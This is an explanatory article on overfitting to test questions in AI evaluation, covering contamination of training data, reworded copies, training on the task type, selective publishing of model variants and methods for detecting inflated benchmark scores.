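# Overfitting to Test Questions and Expert Forecasts of AI Ability

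## What a test score is supposed to show, for people and for machines

Overfitting to a test is success on its questions that does not carry over to other questions measuring the same skill. It matters in artificial intelligence because companies, governments and forecasters judge AI systems largely by test scores. Some of these tests are collections of questions put together for AI. Others are human tests, designed and validated for people, such as school examinations and surveys of adult skills. A high score may mean that a system has the skill or only that it fits those particular questions, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

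Educational researchers have met the same problem with pupils. In 1951, E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of achievement tests, warned that the wide and continued use of a test would in itself weaken the link between its scores and what it was meant to measure. The Harvard education researcher Koretz (2015) quotes this warning in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*.

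### A few items standing in for many

A test item is one question and the rule for scoring its answer. Almost no test contains all the items it could. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine that wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to Education Week's (2008) retelling of the example, but a test has room for perhaps 40. The magazine uses those 40 words only to estimate how an applicant would do on the thousands left out.

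A magazine can test applicants' vocabulary with a sample of words if it chooses them carefully. Words that no applicant knows, such as "siliculose", or that every applicant knows, such as "carpet", don't help distinguish between applicants, but "feckless" does. If the magazine replaces "feckless" with an equally hard word such as "parsimonious", a few individual scores change, but the average over many applicants stays the same. Because the choice among equally hard words hardly matters, the score can also indicate how well applicants know words that aren't on the test.

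If someone teaches every applicant the 40 words on the way in, scores rise but vocabularies barely change, and the ranking reflects who paid attention to the lesson. Koretz calls this score inflation and points out that it doesn't require a flaw in the test. Testing specialists therefore describe the conclusions drawn from a score, rather than the test itself, as valid or invalid. A good final exam in statistics supports a conclusion about how well a student knows statistics, but gives much weaker support for one about how well they know mathematics.

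*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, distinguishes two steps in interpreting a test score. The first infers performance across the whole test domain from the score, and the second infers from that how the test-taker will perform in real life, which is what an employer or a minister would care about. Overfitting breaks the first step, so the second is no longer justified.

### Why the first step usually holds for people

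A pupil could in principle prepare for an arithmetic exam by memorising the answer to every question in circulation, but human memory is limited, so learning to multiply is less work. Test publishers make memorising even harder by keeping many questions secret.

Human skills also tend to come together. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in a volume from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a company that tests a lorry driver's driving but takes for granted that the driver can understand an instruction from the boss. Psychologists rely on the same regularity when they list human abilities, and may group quite different processes under one heading simply because the processes correlate in people. In the same volume, Elliott's *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* points out that every test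 samples only some capabilities, and that its users assume the sample also carries information about the rest. People and AI systems have different cognitive capacities, so an assumption that is safe for one may be unsafe for the other. For instance, testers may have to check whether an AI system has common sense, which they take for granted in adults.

For people, too, the inference from sample to domain can fail badly when teachers have strong reasons to teach to the sample. Koretz and colleagues published the first empirical study of score inflation in 1991. They found third-grade mathematics scores inflated by half a school year, four years after a district changed its tests. Kentucky later attached rewards and penalties to its state test. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores on that test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain, but scores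 on a national test built to the same framework had not risen at all.

### What changes with a machine

Developers build most current AI systems by training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match many examples more closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a language model as a machine-learning system that learns to predict the next word in a text; large ones have billions of parameters and learn from text gathered across the internet. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, such as a few thousand solved exam questions.

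Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model's answer is marked correct if the final result matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and describes their items much as Koretz describes the 40 words, as a sample from a far larger set of possible items. The makers of 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks took items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and only 17.1 per cent drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Scores on many benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of ability in the wider domain, even before any system has been fitted to the items.

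The safeguards that work for people are also weaker for models. A model can memorize much more than a person can, and a public benchmark may be in its training data. Researchers used to control for this by training a model on one set of data and testing it on another. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that testers neither know nor control what a model trained on the web has already seen, and that a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test.

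A single language model now takes on almost any task that a user can describe. The OECD chapter, which grew out of a workshop in October 2020, is therefore out of date in saying that when AI "solves" two tasks, this typically means one system for each. But a broad system's skills need not cluster as a person's do. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, estimated how hard 22 language models found each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. NIST allows that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. If they did not, a model that answers a hard question may still miss an easy one, and a reader who infers its untested skills from experience with human examinees will get them wrong.

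### Overfitting, in statistics and on tests

The word "overfitting" comes from statistics. A flexible enough curve can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements, but only by fitting the noise as well as the pattern, so it may well miss an eleventh measurement by more than a simpler curve would.

The usual way to express this is with two error rates. Let E_train be a model's average error on the examples it trained on, and E_new its expected error on fresh examples from the same source. The distance between them is what *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the generalization gap:

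gap = |E_new − E_train|

A model that errs on 2 per cent of its training examples and 15 per cent of new ones has a gap of 13 percentage points. Researchers cannot observe the error rate on new examples, E_new, directly, because it is an average over all the examples that might turn up. They estimate it on a test set not used in training.

That estimate is reliable only if the model does not depend on the test set. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, a study of image-recognition systems, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) therefore distinguish two kinds of overfitting. Training-set overfitting is the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the test. Test-set overfitting is the difference between accuracy on the test and accuracy on the wider body of data from which the test was drawn. They consider test-set overfitting more important. Unlike training-set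 overfitting, it cannot be detected with the test itself, because the system has adapted to that test.

Overfitting to a test, in AI and in examinations, is a slightly broader form of the second kind. The comparison is between performance on the test and performance on any other items that measure the same skill, including the same questions in different words. The remedy is to score the system on held-out items, which the test's owners keep from the developers and out of the training data.

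### One arithmetic question, three ways

An invented example shows what the comparison can reveal.

- **Original:** Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
- **Reworded:** Pencils come 12 to a box. If Maria buys 4 boxes and then hands 9 pencils to friends, how many will she still have?
- **New numbers and setting:** A café takes delivery of 6 trays of 15 eggs. The cook breaks 8 eggs. How many whole eggs are left?

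The answers are 39, 39 and 82. A system that can read the questions and do the arithmetic gets all three. A system that has only stored the first question with its answer gets 39 on the original but has no stored answer for the other two. A system may also recognise the question about Maria's pencils under any wording and recall 39 each time, so that it passes the first two forms and fails only the one about eggs. Changing the numbers detects this deeper memorisation as well as the shallow kind that rewording detects, because the old answer is no longer right.

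Testers compare accuracy over many questions because a capable system can slip on one and a fitted system can guess it correctly. They also have to keep the questions equally hard. Six times 15 is about as hard as 4 times 12, but if the café had ordered 617 trays of 1,483 eggs, a wrong answer might reflect only trouble with long multiplication. Bean and colleagues note that AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, and its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on its questions is therefore weak evidence that a test-taker can apply the same methods to larger numbers.

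### Three things that look like overfitting

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a system's training data. It is one of several causes of overfitting, though people often use the word to mean overfitting itself. A model may see a test item once in training and retain nothing useful from it. A model can also overfit without contamination. Bean and colleagues explain that when a whole field works for years to raise scores on one benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe another practice, in which developers use what they know about the test's type of task to train a model, but not the test's own data. They do not regard this as malpractice, though they show that it distorts comparisons between models.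 In the pencil example, it would mean fine-tuning on thousands of new problems about boxes and gifts. Whether the model had overfitted would depend on how it then did on the egg problem.

A badly made test is a separate problem. If the answer key for Maria's pencils wrongly gives 37, a capable system loses a mark it deserved, and only a system that has seen the key gains. Both problems occur in tests that are too predictable. Koretz gives the example of a New York seventh-grade standard on comparing numbers in scientific notation. The state set five items on it in four years, and four of them required pupils to pick the largest of four powers-of-ten expressions. A teacher could train a class to look for the largest raised number, and the class would do well without knowing what an exponent is.

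The third case is a real but narrow skill, which is the hardest to distinguish from the others. According to the OECD chapter, chess programs were beating the best human players by the late 1990s, and Go took AI about another 20 years. The chess programs won from positions that nobody had played before, so they had not overfitted. But observers were wrong if they took mastery of chess as a sign of wider intelligence, as they might with a person.

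The line between narrow skill and overfitting depends on the domain the tester has in mind. A program might solve every problem of the pencils-and-eggs type, whatever the wording or numbers, but be unable to do fractions. It would deserve full marks on a test of that type of problem, but the same marks would be misleading if the test were meant to measure school arithmetic. In what follows, general ability means the capacity to do the whole range of tasks that a test is meant to sample. It is relative to the test, so a system can have general ability in school arithmetic without being able to do anything else.

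### Two different forecasts

Kearns remarks that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, and not much about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. NIST makes a related statistical distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because they account for chance in which questions were included, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a model has trained on the benchmark questions, its score overestimates its generalized accuracy, and no margin of error can correct this because it accounts only for chance.

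The same distinction applies to forecasts. Suppose someone asks whether AI will score 90 per cent on a certain school mathematics exam by 2028. Better mathematics, fine-tuning on past papers, a separate program for each type of question, or even leaked questions could produce that score, but only better mathematics would give AI the ability that the score would indicate in a pupil. A forecaster will therefore usually assign a higher probability to the score than to the ability, and the difference largely reflects how much overfitting the forecaster expects.

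Two forecasters can therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still give very different numbers, because one is forecasting the score and the other the ability. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports a similar disagreement among the computer scientists who rated AI on adult numeracy questions for the organisation. Some imagined narrow systems for the separate questions, while others imagined a general system and gave lower ratings.

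## How a system comes to fit the questions of a test

A test score can overstate a system's ability for four main reasons. The training data may contain the test's own items, or it may contain reworded or translated copies of them. The developer may train the model on the test's type of task and answer format, or may try many versions of a model and publish the one that scores best. Several of these often apply to the same system. They inflate scores by different amounts, and some also bring a real improvement in ability.

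### The items themselves are in the training data

When training text includes a test question followed by its answer, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the answer more probable after the question, just as it would for any other text. After dozens of passes, the model is almost certain to produce the answer and can get full marks without working anything out.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* how little ability this takes. They trained six small models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, with 23 million to 220 million parameters, on the test questions of HELM-lite. This public collection has ten test sets, or "scenarios", covering general knowledge, medicine, law, translation, reading and mathematics. The models went over the questions 5 to 100 times, until they had plainly memorised them.

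In one version of the experiment, a model was trained on a single test set and then tested on all ten. A BART model with 69 million parameters, trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, scored 89.7 per cent on that set and less than 3 per cent on each of the other nine. In the other version, a model was trained on nine sets and tested on the tenth. The table shows results for the smallest BART model, with 23 million parameters, next to the best score on the public leaderboard in May 2025. Each figure in the last column comes from a separate run in which that test set was left out of training.

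| Test set | Best model on the leaderboard (%) | Small BART, trained on the set (%) | Small BART, set left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9 | 82.8 | 0.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.6 | 98.6 | 0.1 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 82.9 | 87.4 | 72.1 |

Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25 per cent, so a score of 0.4 per cent suggests that the model was not producing answers in the required form. GPT-2 scored 27 per cent when MMLU was the set left out, so it had perhaps learned the form from the other sets, but hardly any of the knowledge.

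The nine sets the model trained on included NQ-Closed, which comes from the same collection of questions as NQ-Open. NQ-Open was therefore probably not unseen, so the model's score of 72 per cent on it, without training on it directly, is probably not a real exception. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites a survey which found that one of the most common leaks is material from one source ending up in both the training and test data. GPT-2 reportedly scored 96.7 on a translation set it had not trained on, but only 92 to 94 in the runs where it had, which is harder to explain and looks like an error in the table.

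The experiment is a worst case by design. The models were too small to do the tasks, so only memorization could raise their scores. A large model trained on some of a test's questions might have solved many of them anyway. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get a top score without being able to do the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much of a large model's score comes from memorization.

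A rough upper limit is easy to work out if the share of leaked items is known. Suppose a model's true accuracy is *a*, a fraction *c* of the items leaked, and the model memorised every one of them. If the leaked items are no easier than the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a system's true accuracy is 70 per cent and it answers every leaked item correctly, a leak of 10 per cent of the items raises its score to 73 per cent, and a leak of 25 per cent raises it to 77.5 per cent. These leak rates are realistic. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2's developers found more than 10 per cent of MMLU's test questions heavily contaminated, and that OpenAI found 25 per cent of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, in GPT-4's training data.

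### Reworded and translated copies

Developers who want to keep test items out of the training data usually search the data for matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a match of 13 consecutive words as contamination, and for GPT-4 a match of 50 consecutive characters. This kind of filter is fast and simple, but it misses test items that have been slightly reworded.

Yang and colleagues measured how much that matters. They had a strong language model rephrase each test question, and rephrase it again if a filter still caught it. In one GSM8K question, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers, and so the answer, stayed the same. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 2 on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

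After training on reworded test questions, the version with 13 billion parameters rose from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent on GSM8K. Training on the original questions took it to 100, so rewording removed very little of the benefit. But the benefit shrinks as the copies differ more from the originals. On MMLU, the model rose from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent with reworded English questions, and to 80.9 with questions translated into Chinese. CodeLlama, a related programming model, rose from 36.0 to 81.1 per cent on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0. It reached only 48.2 when the copies were solutions in C instead of Python, the language of the test.

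In these cases, the model stores a link between the meaning of a question and its answer, and the exact wording matters less. For example, the system that recalled 39 for Maria's pencils did so however the question was worded.

A filter can also compare meanings. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity threshold is hard to set, because a very high one misses reworded copies and a lower one throws out harmless questions that merely share a subject, such as American history. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the few training examples closest to each test item, and then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was really the same question.

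They used this method to find copies of 8 to 18 per cent of HumanEval's problems in widely used public training sets, including RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data. They also found reworded versions of 12.8 per cent of its problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. A developer who trains on another model's exercises can therefore train on test problems that no person added to the data.

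Checks of this kind have since become more common. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of similarity in meaning. That makes about five million possible pairs, which is manageable, but the number grows with the size of the training data. A model's main training set may hold a large part of the public web, so a check that works for a small fine-tuning set may need far too much computation there.

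### Training on the type of task

A model trained on the type of task in a test, but not on the test's own questions, still learns what an answer should look like and how to approach problems of that kind.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give examples from developers' own reports. The Qwen developers included instructions and responses in the main training data. The StableLM 2 developers rewrote some of their data to resemble question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their training data mixtures after extensively comparing benchmark results. This method can favour test-like material even if no one is looking for it.

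To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when reports of such practices began to appear, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c₀ is the point below which models only guess, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises beyond it. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

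The researchers then gave all 56 models the same preparation, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. Older models gained far more from the extra training, as would be expected if the newer ones had already had similar training. The researchers also produced a similar lead by fine-tuning older models in this way. The fine-tuned models beat untreated copies by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the advantage disappeared once both groups received the full preparation.

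A further experiment counts against the idea that leaked test items could explain part of the newer models' original lead. Testers commonly give a language model a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. They list the options and ask for a letter, or they leave out the list and check which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. On ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the newer models led by about 1 point or less when testers used continuations, and by 11 to 12 points when testers listed the options for the same questions. On MMLU, switching from listed options to continuations cut their lead from 7 points to less than 1. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats. The newer models were mostly better at choosing from listed options, and did not necessarily know more.

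The newer models' lead still matters to someone who uses a model as released, without fine-tuning it, because that person benefits from whatever preparation the model has had. How useful the preparation is outside tests depends on the benchmark. Picking the right letter is of little use elsewhere, but a model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned a good deal of what GSM8K is supposed to measure. The study does undermine the conclusion that newer models got more ability out of the same computation. By its measure, the progress since November 2023 shrinks to about a sixth of its original size once all models have had the same preparation. The study covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, none later than 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

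Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban and athletes came to see as good training. They likewise propose preparing every model equally for a benchmark. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends this as a standard step, because benchmarks of similar skills currently give contradictory rankings. Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer, but the score still does not measure wider ability. A system assembled from one solver per question type, which some of the OECD's experts had in mind, could do very well after such preparation and still fail outside the test.

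### Publishing the best of many variants

In the fourth way, a developer builds many versions of a model, with different settings or mixtures of data, scores each on the test, and publishes the one that scores highest. This needs no test material in the training data. Every score is partly luck, because a model may happen to be good at the particular items on the test, and the version that scores highest is likely to have been lucky.

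Take a test of 500 items and a model that would answer 70 per cent of all possible items correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and its true accuracy, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. Now suppose that a developer has 100 variants, all with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, whose errors are independent of one another. Their scores scatter around 70 in roughly a bell curve. On average, the highest of 100 draws from such a curve lies about 2.5 standard errors above the centre, and 2.5 × 2.05 is about 5 points. The developer publishes a score of 75, and on 500 fresh questions the same model would be expected to score 70.

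| Variants tried | Expected score of the best (%) | Excess over true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 76.6 | 6.6 |

The first few variants add most of the excess, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only another 1.5 points. Lengthening the test to 2,000 items has a larger effect, because it halves the standard error and every figure in the last column.

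Real variants of one model rarely have independent errors, because they share most of their training and so tend to fail on the same items. If two variants get different results on only 20 of the 500 items, their scores can't differ by more than 4 points. Each variant's luck has a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores together, so a developer gains nothing from it by picking the highest-scoring variant. If the correlation between any two variants' scores is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 variants scores about 2.6 points above its true accuracy on average, instead of 5.1.

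*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image-recognition models are very similar in this sense, and that their similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it, both in theory and in experiments. Higher accuracy also helps. At a true accuracy of 95 per cent, the standard error on 500 items is only about 1 point, so a model chosen for its high score is likely to owe less of that score to luck.

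### Many variants on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking of language models. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site computes each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

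The site let some companies test several unreleased models at once without having to publish the results. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

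They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary luck. Two identical models that always give the same answers would get the same score on a fixed set of questions, but on the Arena each copy meets different users, requests and opponents. Their luck is therefore largely independent, and the argument about shared mistakes gives less protection.

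If the margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score roughly 20 points too high by chance. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so neither figure is reliable. If the variants differ in quality, the gain can be larger, and part of it is real. In a second test, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and some of that difference may reflect a real preference among users.

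Private testing also helps a company collect users' requests, since each variant receives its own. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of requests they received rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In January 2025, users repeated word for word 7.3 per cent of the requests from December 2024. A company can therefore train on one month's requests and be tested on some of them the next month.

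To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, and another language model judged the answers. As the share of Arena data increased, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 per cent. Its MMLU scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the training had not made it more knowledgeable. They take this as a sign of overfitting, but MMLU is a weak check on that because a model could become more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. New requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better comparison.

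### When each attempt learns from the last

In the calculation with 100 variants, all of them existed before anyone saw a score, but developers usually look at scores as they go, keep what seemed to help, and build the next version from it. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the next version can benefit from that information.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, illustrate the danger with a simulation. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with random values for 10,000 variables, and assigned every example to one of two classes at random. No method can predict the class with a true accuracy above 50 per cent. An imaginary analyst looks for variables that correlate with the class in the training data, checks them against the held-out data, and keeps those that correlate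 in the same direction in both. The analyst then classifies each example by a vote of the 500 variables with the strongest correlations, and scores over 63 per cent on the held-out data.

Choosing the luckiest of 10,000 random guessers on a test of that size would produce an excess of only about 2 points. The analyst gets 13 because the method adds up hundreds of small coincidences that each passed the check on the held-out data. Using that check to choose what to add up turned the held-out data into training data, so the check is not the safeguard it appears to be.

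If the variants are fixed in advance, the largest likely error grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent. If each submission may depend on earlier scores, Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. The same increase can then multiply the error by ten.

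Both papers offer ways to reuse a test safely by revealing less. If the held-out result agrees with the training result, Dwork and colleagues' procedure reveals only that they agree; otherwise, it gives the analyst a deliberately imprecise version of the held-out result. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so participants learn almost nothing from small gains that are due to luck.

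These results describe the worst case, and overfitting is often milder in practice. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found little overfitting. The errors on the leaderboard were mostly no larger than chance would produce. But Kaggle keeps the answers hidden and limits how often people can submit. On a benchmark with published answers, a developer can score as many versions as it likes in private, and nobody can limit what it learns from the scores.

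### Accident, intent and usable skill

A system can come to fit a test's questions without anyone cheating. Test items and reworded copies of them mostly enter the training data by accident, in web pages or in exercises that another model wrote. A developer could also add them on purpose, as Hasan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did for their experiments, and the score would look the same. Training on the type of task in the test is usually a deliberate choice, but a developer can also end up doing it unintentionally by picking whichever data mixture gives the best benchmark results. Comparing versions is a normal part of building a model, and the best version's score is too high even if the developer is honest. A developer who chooses not to publish the other versions' scores prevents outsiders from correcting for this selection.

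Training on the type of task is the most likely to teach something useful, especially when the practice problems resemble the work that users want done. Leaked items teach much less, though they can still teach something. A model that learned a historical fact from a leaked MMLU question does know that fact, but the fact is meant to serve as a sample of everything else the model might know. Reworded copies add little more than the ability to recognise the same question in another form. Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good variants teaches nothing, because it doesn't change any of the models. If the variants differ in quality, the developer may well get a better model this way, but its score will still, on average, exaggerate how good it is.

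## Asking the same question in different words

Developers usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely check whether a test's questions were in it. They can still reword the questions, as in the example of Maria's pencils, and see whether the model does as well on the new versions. A model that relies on the familiar wording should do worse. The score gap is the model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the reworded ones.

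Most studies find a gap, often of a few percentage points, and many attribute it to overfitting. But a model can also lose points because it is sensitive to any change in wording, because the new version is harder or faulty, or by chance.

### Making a second version of a test

In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure, the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD). They applied it mainly to MMLU, using all 14,079 test questions.

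Cohen-Inger and colleagues used language models to reword each question, making one set of rewordings with Claude 3.5 Haiku and another with DeepSeek 3. They instructed the models to leave technical terms, units and equations alone and not to make the question any clearer. For example, "When did the first Jaina temples appear?" became "At what point in time were the initial Jaina temples established?" The answer options stayed the same.

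The researchers then checked that each rewording kept the original meaning. They used software to compare the embeddings of the two versions, and another language model, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether an expert would give the same answer to both. o3 flagged 1 or 2 per cent of the rewordings. People reviewed the pairs that did badly on either check, about a fifth of MMLU, and revised them until they passed. Finally, each model under test answered both versions, and the researchers compared its answers question by question.

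### Counting the answers that changed

An invented example shows why the comparison has to be made question by question. Two models each get 400 of 500 original questions right, and 385 of the reworded ones. Both models' scores fall by 3 percentage points.

| Original, then reworded | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 380 | 335 |
| Right, then wrong | 20 | 65 |
| Wrong, then right | 5 | 50 |
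| Wrong, then wrong | 95 | 50 |

Model A changed its answer from right to wrong four times as often as from wrong to right. Model B's results changed on 115 questions, but nearly as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Model B is much more sensitive to wording, but there is weaker evidence that the original wording helped it.

McNemar's test, which Cohen-Inger and colleagues use, makes this precise. It ignores the questions on which nothing changed. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the original wording gives no advantage, each change is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the changes are from an even split:

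χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

By convention, a result above 3.84 counts as statistically significant, because chance would exceed it only 5 per cent of the time. For model A, χ² is 15² / 25 = 9, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 1,000. For model B, χ² is 15² / 115, or about 2, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 16 times in 100. A tester who compared only the totals, as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions, would find neither gap significant.

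When very few results change, it is simpler to treat each change as a coin toss. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) examines how well language models turn written problems into mathematical optimisation problems. As a check, it compares Claude Opus's results on problem texts written by GPT-5 and by Claude. On one type of problem, seven results went from right to wrong with Claude's text, and none went the other way. The probability that seven fair tosses all land on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6 per cent. The paper gives 2.3 per cent, which matches the formula above with a standard correction for small counts. On another type, six results got worse and five got better, the most even split possible for eleven changes.

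The seven changes may be weaker evidence than they seem. The authors ran each problem twice and counted every run, so the seven could come from only four problems. If either direction were equally likely, four problems would all change in the same direction one time in eight. McNemar's test assumes that the changes are independent, but two runs of the same problem are not.

On a very long test, even tiny gaps can be statistically significant. If rewording the questions changed a tenth of a model's results on MMLU, a net loss of 74 questions, or about half a percentage point, would be significant. A significant gap is probably not due to chance, but it may still be small, and overfitting may not be the cause.

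### How far scores fall

Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested five GPT models from OpenAI and 27 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 27 billion parameters. All five GPT models and 22 of the open-weight models, 84 per cent of the 32 tested, did significantly worse on Claude's rewordings.

The headline figure, an average drop of 2.75 per cent, leaves out the models whose drop was not significant. With them included, the average for the open-weight models is 2.15 per cent. The headline figure is also a percentage of each model's original score, not a number of percentage points. GPT-5-mini, for instance, went from 90.56 to 88.35 per cent correct, a loss of 2.2 points, or 2.4 per cent of its original score. A few of the published figures are also inconsistent. One Gemma model is reported to have lost 12 points of accuracy, but the number of questions it lost comes to less than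 2 points.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They then tested 34 models on the originals and the new versions. The average model gave at least two different answers across the six versions for 15 to 30 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark.

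They also built 1,000 mixed tests, choosing one version of each question at random, and compared each model's scores on these with its score on the original test. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored above their usual range on the original wording, five scored within it and one scored below it. If the original were one of six equally good ways to ask each question, about as many models should have scored below the range as above it. So the original wording seems to have an advantage, unless the new versions share a fault.

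The reworded questions may share a flaw on some benchmarks. GPT-4o mini, which reworded them, had instructions that if a text was a sentence fragment, it should "complete it in a natural way". In HellaSwag, the model being tested must pick the right continuation of an unfinished description. Once GPT-4o mini has finished the description, perhaps none of the options fits well.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, report larger drops on a much smaller test. Six models averaged 61.5 per cent on 100 MMLU questions and 56.4 per cent on reworded versions. The average was 54.5 per cent when indirect descriptions replaced the names of key people and things, which arguably makes a question harder because the reader has to work out who or what is meant. Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points on the plain rewordings, but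 GPT-4o, which had written them, gained 8.9.

With 100 questions, swings of this size can be close to what chance produces. If 21 results changed, a net change of nine would only just be statistically significant. Reddy M and Karmakar report no paired test. The original scores are also strangely low. GPT-4o got 58.8 per cent here, but 83.9 per cent on the whole of MMLU in the C-BOD study. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.2 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the scoring may have missed correct answers.

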